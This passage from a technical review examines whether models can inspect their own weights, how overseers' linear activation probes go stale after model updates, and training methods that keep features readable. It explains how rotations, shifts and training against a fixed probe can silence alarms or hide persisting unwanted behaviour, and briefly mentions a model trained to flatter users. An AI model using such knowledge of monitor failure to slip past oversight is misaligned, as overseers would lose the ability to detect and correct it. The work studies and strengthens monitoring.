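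The 9B model did not remark on the damage in a copy of itself, even after printing the number that revealed it. It had printed the spread of every matrix of the relevant kind, and the damaged matrix differed from the others by a factor of about eight.

### Inspection by measurement

The 27B model found the damaged matrix by computing a ratio, and its layer-8 direction by subtracting two averages. Anyone with the same files and code would get the same numbers. Even its description of its own failing, that its reasoning was sound but too long, followed from the graded answers it had received. An outside engineer would work the same way, and nothing in the sessions required the model to be inspecting itself.

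The repaired rows also suggest that the model could not report its own weights. It was running on the undamaged weights while it edited the files, so if it could have reported the original values, it could have written them back. Instead, the repaired rows were essentially unrelated to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.002. This doesn't prove that the model couldn't have recovered the originals, because the clipping rule made no attempt to do so, but the repair shows no sign that the model used any such access.

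To test for privileged access in Binder and colleagues' sense, researchers would need to give a different model the same files and tools and check whether it does worse. Fan and colleagues did not make this comparison. The closest evidence comes from outside editors with different tasks and budgets, and it does not suggest that a model has an advantage in editing itself. In *Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra edited the 2B model that had failed to edit itself. The edit and a rule that cuts off long reasoning together raised the model's average on six image tests from 65.2 to 72.3 percent, but the rule alone raised it to 71.3 percent. In earlier work that *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) replicates, Astra's edit raised a 0.8B model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

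Astra is much more capable than the models it edited, so these results can't separate access from skill. A fairer test, modeled on Binder and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o and Llama, would have two similarly capable models each inspect its own files and the other's. The researchers could also mislabel the files. If a model inspects its own weights equally well when told they belong to another model, knowing that they are its own doesn't help.

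Agreement between sessions is another clue. In *Temporal Weight Surgery*, Asgarov and Thomas (2026) asked Astra to find out why TimeLens-8B, a model that locates events in videos, gives wrong times. Three independent sessions traced a dropped digit to the same matrix in layer 34 and changed nearly the same output direction. The 27B model's sessions on itself had no such agreement. It submitted edits to layer 8, layer 63 and all the linear-attention layers. In two sessions that ended in withdrawal, it had moved the same kind of decay parameter in opposite directions. A model that could sense why it fails to stop would probably be more consistent. But a dropped digit may have one clear cause, while many parts of a network can influence when an answer ends.

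Measurement also has limits. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) audits a language model that reads small image classifiers. The model did arithmetic at the edges of a network, but the audit found no evidence that it traced the computation in between. When the researcher shuffled the class labels, the model's arithmetic was still correct, but it gave the wrong class names. Running the network helps. Given only the weights, Astra failed all four times it tried to spot a model that had learned to flatter its users, but with a tool for measuring attention it was right on all three pairs of models it compared.

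### When the inspector changes too

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the inspecting model never changes. Its edits affect only the runs it requests, and the next session starts from the base weights. After its first edit, the model is therefore studying a model slightly different from itself. It can describe the edit accurately because it wrote the code and the conversation is still in its context. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the edited model could say what had changed without that conversation.

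In two other studies, the edited model replaced the original. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B proposed small edits to itself, and a fixed procedure kept those that helped on practice questions. Each kept edit changed the model that proposed the next one. The best resulting models scored 62.2 percent on one mathematics test, up from 11.8 percent, and 32.2 percent on another, up from 7.0 percent.

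Yet the model's explanations of its edits were often wrong. According to its explanation, the edit that scored 61.0 percent undid a mistaken multiplication by −1.979, but the edit actually multiplied the weights by that number. Its explanation of another edit reads, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11." When the list of tensors was in layer order, 62 percent of its valid edits went to the first layer listed. A random search without a model did as well on the first test, though not on the second. The original model failed to finish about 90 percent of its answers, so almost any edit that stopped it from repeating itself could help. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model that made it understood the weights. The same applies to the 27B model, whose best edit also reduced the share of unfinished answers, from 33.6 to 26.1 percent.

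Ling and colleagues also ran a version in which the original model kept proposing the edits and only the model answering the questions changed. This version did about as well on average, so the editor did not clearly get better or worse when it changed too.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) used a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B. In each of five generations, the current model wrote eight candidate edits, and the best one became part of the next editor if it raised accuracy on 500 hidden problems. Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 76.30 to 77.75 percent. The fifth generation produced no improvement. Zhang and Li argue that the editor improves along with the model, but they report no comparison with an editor that stays fixed, so the later gains may not depend on the earlier ones.

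All three studies score edits by whether accuracy rises. A test of whether a changing model can report on its own parameters would need more:

1. The updated model inspects its current files, and the original model inspects the same files with the same budget. If the updated model's reports are worse, the updates have damaged its ability to inspect.
2. Researchers plant changes that they can check, including harmless ones, and sometimes make no change.
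3. The model has no transcript, notes or log that it could quote.
4. An unrelated model of similar skill receives the same files.
5. Every report names the version it describes, and the questions return after further updates.

Speed would matter too. The checked sessions were limited to three hours. If a model on Composer's five-hour cycle needed all three hours, it would finish its report about two hours before the next release.

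A mild version of Fan and colleagues' damage would suit such a test, because the model doing the inspecting could be the damaged one. With noise at 60 times the normal spread instead of 200, the model was barely affected, solving 66.7 percent of a set of easy problems compared with 69.8 percent undamaged. With the same draw of noise, the largest weight in the damaged matrix would still be about 420 times the median, so this ratio would reveal the damage. At 20 times the normal spread, the ratio would be about 140, below the 162.3 of a healthy matrix, and would no longer be enough to identify the damaged one. A model that then found the damaged matrix more often than an equally skilled outsider would have some access that the outsider lacked.

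## Overseers' probes after the model has changed

The 27B model had up to three hours to inspect its weight files. An overseer deciding whether to block a request can't wait that long, but a probe gives an answer almost immediately. The probe measures only one property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a request is harmful, so it can't describe an update in general.

Rubin and colleagues altered a model's activations and found that their probes located the change more often than the model did. However, they fitted a new probe to every checkpoint. The overseer of a model that keeps learning will often have only a probe fitted to an earlier checkpoint, which may no longer be accurate.

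### How a probe is fitted

Fitting a linear probe, the most common kind, takes four steps:

1. Collect texts with known labels, for example 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones.
2. Run the model on each text and record the activations at one layer as a vector x.
3. Find weights w and an offset b for which the score w·x + b is usually high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
4. Choose a threshold T, and raise an alarm whenever the score reaches it.

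The probe has one weight for each activation in the layer, or 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Its score depends only on where the activation vector x lies along the direction of the weight vector w, so it doesn't change when an update moves x at right angles to w. It does change when an update moves x along w, even if the model treats the request exactly as before.

Ordinary training can change how a layer encodes harmfulness without changing the model's behavior, because it adjusts all the layers together and later layers can adapt to the new encoding. The probe is not part of the model, so training does not adjust it to match. An overseer who tested only the model's replies would not notice this representation drift.

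### Rotation and shift

Suppose a layer has just two activations. Harmless requests cluster around (−1, 0) and harmful ones around (1, 0), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The best linear probe simply reads the first activation. If we pick one harmful and one harmless request at random, their scores differ by 2 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The harmful request therefore scores higher with probability

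$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.92$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A threshold of 1.33 gives false alarms on 1 percent of harmless requests and catches 37 percent of harmful ones.

Now an update rotates the representation by 60°. The centers move to (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87) and stay as far apart as before. But the old probe uses only the first activation, where the gap has shrunk from 2 to 1, so its AUC falls to Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76. Refitting the probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) restores the AUC to 0.92 because the information is still in the activations.

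A different update adds 1.5 to the first activation for every request. All the scores rise by the same amount, so their order and the AUC stay the same, but many more harmless requests now reach the threshold.

| After the update | AUC | False alarms | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
| rotation by 60°, old probe | 0.76 | 3% | 20% |
| rotation by 60°, refitted probe and new threshold | 0.92 | 1% | 37% |
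| shift by +1.5, old probe | 0.92 | 20% | 88% |
| shift by −1.5, old probe | 0.92 | under 0.01% | 3% |

The last row is the most dangerous for an overseer, because the alarms stop and the AUC gives no hint of a problem.

### How often probes go stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes to the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Five probes monitored each of four properties at each of six layers. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again. This gave 2,520 cells, each representing one probe tested after one update.

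Some of the updates quantized the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it could run with fewer computing resources. The others fine-tuned it with rank-16 LoRA adapters on general instructions, safe behavior or the removal of personal information.

| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
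| quantization of weights only, other methods | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, attached | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter trained on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Attached and merged adapters did almost exactly the same damage, as expected, because W + BA and W′ are the same matrix. Quantization is meant to preserve the model's outputs, and it seems to leave the activations mostly in place too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, and a system that learns from use changes much more like a fine-tuned model than a quantized one.

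The four monitors differed widely:

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| requests a model should refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |
| high-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |

The refusal probes stayed stable even though some adapters trained refusal directly, so an update doesn't necessarily damage the probe for whatever it trains. The personal-information probes did degrade, and other adapters had changed how the models handle such information. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which the model may encode in directions that training easily displaces.

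An overseer with little time between updates can use a predictor to decide which probes to check first. Duan trained one on facts available before the update, such as the layer and how far apart a probe's two classes were. For types of update it had not seen, its predicted AUC changes had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the real ones, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. The ranking can't replace a new measurement, and the evidence comes from only two fairly small models.

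### Large updates that leave a probe working

Some much heavier retraining does little damage to probes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for unsafe requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on about 800,000 examples that a stronger model had helped to produce.

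The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°. In the two-activation example, a rotation of 35° would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.88. But the measured changes in AUC ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.027, and larger rotations did not predict larger losses. The example assumes equal noise in every direction, whereas real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly in others. An overseer therefore can't judge from the angle alone how well a probe still works.

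These results largely agree with Duan's where the two studies overlap, although they seem much better overall. Tsatsos used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Duan's refusal probes, the most stable of the four kinds, used the same set. Tsatsos also chose the layer that worked best on the training data, while Duan included every probe that had worked reasonably well before the update.

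A probe that still works after an update may not detect quite the property an overseer cares about. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of a separate set of prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. The probes therefore partly detect how harmful a prompt sounds, which may be easier for a model to preserve than its judgment of whether the prompt is harmful.

The stage of training may also matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions fitted at successive training stages of the Olmo models. The directions for the three later stages are less than 4° apart (cosine similarity of at least 0.998). They differ from the base model's direction by about 44° in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34° in the 32-billion-parameter one. Later updates to a released model might move its activations less, since it has already been through the stage with the largest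 movement. But small adapters still made many probes stale in Duan's models, which were also past that stage.

### Whether the information has moved or gone

Refitting a probe on the updated model helps to distinguish information that has moved from information that has been lost. If the new probe works as well as the old one did on the original model, the information has only moved. In 42 cells that Duan checked this way, the refitted probes recovered a median of 98.1 percent of the lost AUC.

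Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found faster drift in very small models that were still in training. The models learned from synthetic, templated stories, so the researcher knew every fact a probe should find. After 1,500 more training steps, the old probes performed close to chance in all three models tested. Probes transferred between models trained from different random initializations failed in all six pairs.

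In all nine cases, an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, restored the probes' performance. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required stretching or mixing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions. These proportions come from three of the nine cases, only one of which was a later checkpoint of the same model.

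Dingeto also found that even new probes failed when training pushed a model's activations toward an imperfect reconstruction of themselves. In a language model that had received extra training to keep certain words readable, the AUC of new probes fell from about 0.98 to 0.83 within 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) used prompts that assign a task to each of several names, then ask for the task of one of them. A probe reads the right task from the model's activations. As a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model underwent reinforcement learning on coding rewards, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

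Refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost, or about half. Movement probably doesn't explain all of the remaining loss. The model may have come to hold the information less reliably, or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison doesn't separate rotation from loss of information, and a related test on these checkpoints showed no clear trend for refitted probes. The model's own accuracy on a harder version of the task fell from 0.590 to 0.510, so a lower reading from a new probe could reflect a real change.

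The same ambiguity affects probes for truth. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on invented documents. A probe had been fitted to the original model to distinguish real things from fictional ones, and its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after the fine-tuning. But the model's beliefs had also changed, and it now gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent. If the probe scored Harry Potter as real, comparing that score with the facts couldn't show whether the probe was stale or was correctly reading the model's new belief.

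How developers apply an update also affects how well the probe works. When Nutter and colleagues learned the same update on the base model and then added it to the finished one, the probe's AUC fell only to 0.75. In Llama-3.3-70B, neither method lowered it by more than 0.02. Further training can also partly reverse the drift. After a second round with a different aim, the AUC in the directly fine-tuned Qwen model rose from 0.65 to 0.75.

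### Realignment without labels

Refitting needs labeled examples. Realignment needs only the same texts run through both checkpoints. If $x_i$ is the old model's activation vector for text i and $x'_i$ is the new model's, the overseer looks for a matrix A and a vector c that make

$$\sum_i \lVert A x'_i + c - x_i \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, then applies the old probe to Ax′ + c. In the two-activation example, A rotates everything back by 60°. Nobody has to know which texts are harmful.

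Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. Maps fitted to mismatched texts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing the texts correctly.

A probe counted as "repaired" if it regained at least half of the AUC it had lost or ended above 0.70, which is a fairly loose standard. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 and recovered to 0.90 would count. But the detailed results are better than the standard requires. The personal-information probes, for example, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

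This seems to conflict with the reinforcement-learning result, where even new probes stayed below the original accuracy. A little algebra shows how the two fit together. The old probe's score on realigned activations is

$$w \cdot (Ax' + c) + b = (A^{\top} w) \cdot x' + (w \cdot c + b)$$

which is just another linear probe on the new activations. Realignment is therefore a way to choose a new linear probe without labels, and it can't do better than the best linear probe for the new model. Where refitting recovers nearly everything, as in Duan's cells, realignment can too. If the best possible probe has become worse, realignment can't make up the difference.

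The updates also differed. Duan's were low-rank adapters from a single round of fine-tuning, while the reinforcement learning ran over a long series of checkpoints. Nobody has reported realignment results for that series. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes another study that carried probes through several stages of training in two models. Realignment closed much of the gap in that study, but it sometimes leveled off below the performance of a refitted probe or did worse than leaving the old probe unchanged. I expect realignment to work well after a small adapter update, but I would not rely on it after months of learning without testing it.

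### When the alarm threshold fails

The AUC measures only how well a probe ranks requests, but an alarm also depends on its threshold. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds after 16 public model updates. They tested some updates on two sets of prompts, which gave 18 cases.

The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one, although the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes was stale. Two updates to Mistral-7B had opposite effects:

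| Update | AUC | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model to first instruction-trained version | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% |
| first to second instruction-trained version | 0.978 → 0.973 | fell by about 94% | 73.8% → 36.5% |

The first update resembles the shift of +1.5 in the example, and the second resembles the shift of −1.5. An overseer who saw fewer alarms after the second update might have concluded that users had become better behaved.

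Later post-training steps in two other model families changed the false-alarm rate by at most about 22 percent. This again suggests that updates to an already trained model may do less damage. But most of the updates with larger effects started from a base model and fed it text in a different format, so the comparison can't show what made the difference.

The size of an update is also a poor guide to how far off a probe's thresholds will be. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on three sets of examples for 25, 100 and 400 steps. In all three, the thresholds were furthest off after 25 steps. They did one training run per set, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere, but an overseer can't assume that a short update is safe.

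The overseer can find this fault easily by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting the alarms. Across 156 combinations of update, prompt set and layer, this check identified about 94 percent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly found no such change in 89 percent of the others. A check based on the AUC identified 2 percent of those changes.

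The repair also takes little work. When Shire and Kim chose new thresholds using 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate returned to within 2 percent of its target in the nine cases they report. Detection doesn't necessarily recover, though. After the first Mistral update, the new threshold caught 35.1 percent of harmful prompts, down from 39.6 percent before the update.

A probe still needs a new threshold after realignment. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a general linear map, and in 13 of 27 with a rotation-like map. A realigned probe can therefore rank requests correctly but still raise far too many alarms, or too few.

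### Probes that read relative positions

A probe might need less repair if it didn't depend on the activations' absolute positions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how its activations compare with those of a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. If g(x) joins the activations from all layers for text x, and $a_i$ is the i-th anchor, the probe receives the angles

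$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x) \cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert\, \lVert g(a_i) \rVert}\right)$$

Most of the tests used 300 anchors, so the probe had 300 inputs regardless of the model's size. After an update, the overseer runs the new model on the anchors once, without labels, and keeps using the same probe.

Rotating all the activations together leaves every angle unchanged, so the 60° rotation would do no harm, but a shift can still do harm by changing the angles. In the example, the two centers start at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which are 180° apart from the origin. After a shift of +1.5, they are at (0.5, 0) and (2.5, 0), and the angle between them is zero. Dingeto found that rotation accounts for only about half of the drift, which suggests that anchors can't remove all of it.

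Bakker and Louizos found that these probes kept their performance better than standard ones after model updates. The probes even worked across separately trained models, keeping on average at least 85 percent of their advantage over guessing. But some losses were large. In predicting the right answer to questions from a test of common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.891 within one model and 0.725 across models. Transfer also sometimes failed even though the new model's activations clearly encoded the property, so an overseer still has to test the probe on each new version.

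### The cost when updates never stop

Realignment seems to require little storage or compute for a system like Composer. If the overseer uses 7,000 reference texts, about as many as Dingeto used, and stores 4,096 activations per text at 2 bytes each, the old activations for one layer take up 57 megabytes. At Composer's pace of updates, the overseer would run about 34,000 texts a day, which is small compared with the data Cursor trains on. A probe check could be part of the tests before each release.

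Larger models may need more texts, however. Dingeto's models had 256 activations per layer, and a map for 4,096 activations has about 256 times as many entries to estimate. The overseer should also keep the old checkpoint, because the stored activations won't cover new topics added to the reference set.

The number of texts needed grows quickly if copies of a model learn separately. With 100,000 personal copies that each change once a day, the same procedure would take 700 million texts a day. If a model changes with every input, the overseer would have to freeze a copy first, because the reference texts would otherwise change the model.

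The overseer could map each checkpoint to the one before it and chain the maps together, but small errors would accumulate over many updates. If each map preserved 98 percent of the gap between the two classes, only 36 percent would remain after 50 updates, or about ten days on Composer's schedule. The AUC in the example would fall from 0.92 to 0.70. Mapping each new checkpoint directly to the original avoids this, provided a single linear map can still describe all the accumulated movement.

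Realignment can also hide a genuine change in the model, because it fits the new activations to the old ones, and more computing can't fix this. For example, if the model has come to believe that Harry Potter is a real person and the reference texts mention him, the realigned probe may still indicate the old belief. The overseer should choose reference texts on which the model's view hasn't changed, but may not know which those are.

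Overseers still need labeled examples to check the repair. They can reuse labels such as "this request is harmful", which stay valid when the model changes. But if a probe predicts the model's own behavior, such as whether it will answer a question correctly, an update can make the old labels wrong, and someone has to measure the behavior again.

A falling score is especially hard to interpret when developers use the probe in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that training against a fixed probe can lower its score while the unwanted behavior persists. A system that kept learning this way could appear to improve with every update. Refitting the probe as the model changes is meant to prevent this, but the overseer would still need to check the model's behavior directly.

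## Training methods that keep a changing model readable

Refitting and realignment repair a probe after an update moves the model's activations. Developers can also change the training so that each update moves the activations less or keeps certain information readable by a probe. How well this can work depends on what ordinary training does to information inside a model.

### How learning moves a feature

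Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, treat a layer's activations as a sum of features. A feature is a pattern such as "yellow", and its vector $\phi_i$ gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes it:

$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly the pattern is present in input x. A later layer or an overseer's probe reads the feature by multiplying the activations by a reader vector.

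Training can rotate a feature's vector or change its length. The feature's allocated capacity measures how much of its direction it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the feature itself, so the capacity is 1 if its vector is at right angles to all the others. For example, suppose a layer with two activations encodes feature 1 as (1, 0) and feature 2 as (0, 1), and a reader (1, 0) picks out feature 1.

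| Change | Capacity of feature 1 | Output of the old reader | Best new reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| both vectors rotate by 60° | 1 | 0.5f₁ − 0.87f₂ | (0.5, 0.87), as good as the original |
| only vector 1 rotates by 60° | 0.57 | 0.5f₁ | (2, 0), which doubles any noise |
| vector 1 also shrinks by half | 0.25 | 0.25f₁ | (4, 0), which quadruples any noise |
| vector 1 shrinks to zero | 0 | 0 | none |

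In the first row, the feature is intact but later layers misread it. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and a new reader fixes it. Most of Duan's stale probes seem to have had this problem. In the other rows, the feature has lost capacity because it overlaps with another feature or has faded (become shorter). Masip and colleagues argue that later layers can't recover lost capacity, and that overlapping features never have a perfect linear reader. The second claim is too strong for this example, where the reader (2, 0) still separates the two features exactly. But networks often encode more features than a layer has activations, and then interference may be unavoidable.

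To find out when learning causes these changes, they analyze a small "feature-reader model". A probe w reads the activations and predicts a label, $\hat y = w \cdot a(x)$. The model first learns task A, then learns task B with a new probe, by gradient descent on half the squared error. On average, one step of training on task B changes the vector of feature i by

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j S_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w$$

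where η is the step size and

- $\gamma_j = w \cdot \phi_j$ is how strongly the new probe reads feature j
- $S_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i f_j$, which is large when the two features are often active together
- $\beta_i$ is the average of $y f_i$, which is how well feature i predicts the correct label.

The sum over j equals the average of $\hat y f_i$, so the bracket is the average of the prediction error times the feature's activity. A feature's vector therefore moves only if the feature is active while the model makes errors on task B, and it always moves along the new probe's direction. Suppose the new probe is (0, 1), feature 1 has activity 1, and the prediction is too low by 2. With a step size of 0.1, feature 1's vector moves from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2). It now overlaps with feature 2, although the new probe did not read feature 1 before the step.

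The best case is a new task that activates none of the old features, because their vectors then stay where they are. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step, removes this protection. The worst case is a new task that activates the old features but requires them to count toward the opposite answer. In simulations with five tasks, features that stayed active but had become uninformative lost the most capacity. Adding layers increased the loss of capacity.

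Masip and colleagues also trained an image model on five pairs of object classes, one pair after another. The important features did not overlap much more than before, but their vectors became shorter, or faded. A new classifier built from the features' new directions recovered accuracy on the first pair but very little on the others, which suggests that fading caused most of the accuracy loss. They call this result preliminary because their tool for finding features is approximate. In Duan's language models, by contrast, refitted probes recovered nearly everything, so how much information training destroys probably depends a lot on the model and the data.

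### Making important weights hard to move

The oldest of the methods considered here protects individual weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After a network has learned task A, EWC estimates an importance $F_i$ for each weight from the average squared gradient, which shows how sharply the network's output probabilities respond to that weight. Training on task B then minimizes

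$$\text{loss on task B} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight i, $a_i$ is its value after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty acts like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights. Suppose a weight is at 1 after task A, and the loss on task B is ½θ², which would bring it to 0. With the penalty, it settles at λF/(1 + λF). If λF is 9, the weight stops at 0.9, and if λF is 1/9, it goes all the way to 0.1.

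Networks trained with EWC learned a long series of digit-recognition tasks, and their errors grew only modestly. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead penalized changes to every weight equally, the network remembered the first task but could not learn the second properly. An agent trained on ten Atari games in turn learned several with EWC but never more than one without it. Even with EWC, it scored lower than ten separate networks would have. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the original paper, also found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly worse learning of new tasks.

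EWC stores three numbers per weight: its current value, its old value and its importance. The importance values record what the network relied on, but the model can't report them because they are used only in the training loss and never enter the forward pass. An engineer can print them, but a high value shows only that a weight mattered for task A, not what it does. The record can also be wrong. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only in directions where, according to F, it would have no effect, the agent played just as badly as when the noise merely spared the important weights. EWC also doesn't protect weights that carry information the output on task A doesn't depend on, even if an overseer's probe reads that information.

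### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

EWC penalizes changes to weights, whereas in-cell learning sets a hard limit on how far each weight can move. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a released 4-bit model, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes and a scale shared by a block of weights. A cell is the range of values that round to the same code, and the method writes new knowledge only by moving weights within their cells.

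Suppose the stored values are 0.1 apart (real ones are unevenly spaced). A stored weight of 0.3 then stands for everything from 0.25 to 0.35. Liu and colleagues leave a margin of 1 percent of the cell's width at each end, so the weight can move by up to 0.049 in either direction. The model that answers users has the weights

$$W = \hat W + M \odot \tanh\left(c\,BA^{\top}\right)$$

where Ŵ holds the stored weights, M holds the distance from each one to the nearer edge of its cell, c is a constant, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Training changes only A and B. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If it gives 0.5, the example weight becomes 0.3245, which still rounds to 0.3.

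The proof that the released file survives has three steps:

1. By definition, every value in a cell rounds to the stored code, as long as the scale stays the same.
2. Since tanh never reaches −1 or 1, no values of A and B can take a weight out of its cell.
3. The margin is wider than the rounding error from saving the weights, so the saved weights also round to the stored codes.

The result holds at every step of training, whatever the data or learning rate, but it depends on each condition. If someone recalculates a block's scale from its largest weight, changing that weight can change the code of another weight in the block that training did not alter. The third step failed at first in an 8-billion-parameter model because 16-bit storage was too coarse for some blocks with very small scales. After one update, 37,443 of 6.9 billion weights no longer matched their codes. Freezing the 272,192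 weights in such blocks removed all the mismatches.

The limit itself seems to do little harm. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 invented facts, with and without the limit. Recall was 0.5 percentage points lower with the limit, with a 95 percent interval from 5.0 points lower to 4.0 points higher. With their best setting, the model recalled 66.7 percent of the facts, but writing them into the model made it worse at predicting unrelated text. Perplexity on that text, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 28.7 to 42.3.

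Repeated updates also use up the space. In four task sequences with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each task left about 78 to 85 percent of the space available before it. At 80 percent per task, only about a tenth would remain after ten tasks. The operator can restore the space by rounding the current weights to a new 4-bit file, a step Liu and colleagues call consolidation, but this changes the released file. Even with consolidation after every second task, an 8-billion-parameter model's recall of newly taught facts fell from 76.1 to 37.6 percent over six tasks.

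Liu and colleagues break the claim that a released file can keep learning into a chain of eight steps. They prove one step, that training can't leave the cells, and support six others with measurements. They leave open the eighth step, that writing and consolidating can go on without limit. Over nine consolidations, the scales grew by about a third in total and had not leveled off.

The unchanged file reveals little about the model that users talk to. Liu and colleagues say that their check certifies nothing about content, so an update full of false facts would pass it. In one case, when they moved every weight back into its cell after an update whose training had broken down, the perplexity was 2.1 million. A probe for the released model can therefore become outdated even though the file has not changed.

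An overseer gets an exact copy of the starting model and the update as a separate file, which is 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. Some weight readers need the update in this form. But tanh turns a low-rank product into an update of much higher rank, from 16 to 512 in one test. A reader trained on low-rank adapters might therefore not handle it well.

### Penalizing drift in features

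Protecting weights is an imprecise way to protect what a model represents, because one weight can serve many features. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, measured this imprecision in Gemma-2 9B. Protecting the neurons that mattered for one task constrained other tasks' features 91 to 96 percent as much as that task's own features. When they protected features directly, the figure was 43 to 61 percent.

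Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often give such features a name. The autoencoders for Gemma have 16,384 features at each of three layers. The drift $d_i$ of a feature is the average size of the change in its value, compared with a reference version of the model. Training minimizes

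$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i p_i \max(0,\ d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \max(0,\ \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2$$

where N is the number of features, $m_i$ is how much the new task uses feature i, and $p_i$ is how strongly to preserve it. The first penalty begins only when a feature drifts by more than the allowance $\varepsilon_s$. The second applies when a feature that the task uses moves too little, because a model could otherwise avoid drift by not learning. EWC is the special case with weights in place of features, no allowance and no second penalty.

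One version of the method stores no old data. It preserves the features that the new task doesn't use, and keeps only a 197-kilobyte list per task, compared with 6.5 gigabytes for EWC. The other version saves activations from 200 texts per earlier task and preserves every feature on those texts. Ning and colleagues trained Gemma on eight tasks in a row:

| Method | Average score right after learning each task | Share of score kept at the end | Final average score | Seconds per training step |
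|---|---|---|---|---|
| no protection | 0.564 | 69.3% | 0.379 | 1.70 |
| EWC | 0.584 | 89.6% | 0.524 | 1.80 |
| feature penalty, no stored data | 0.580 | 93.2% | 0.539 | 1.88 |
| feature penalty, stored activations | 0.570 | 97.0% | 0.559 | 2.26 |

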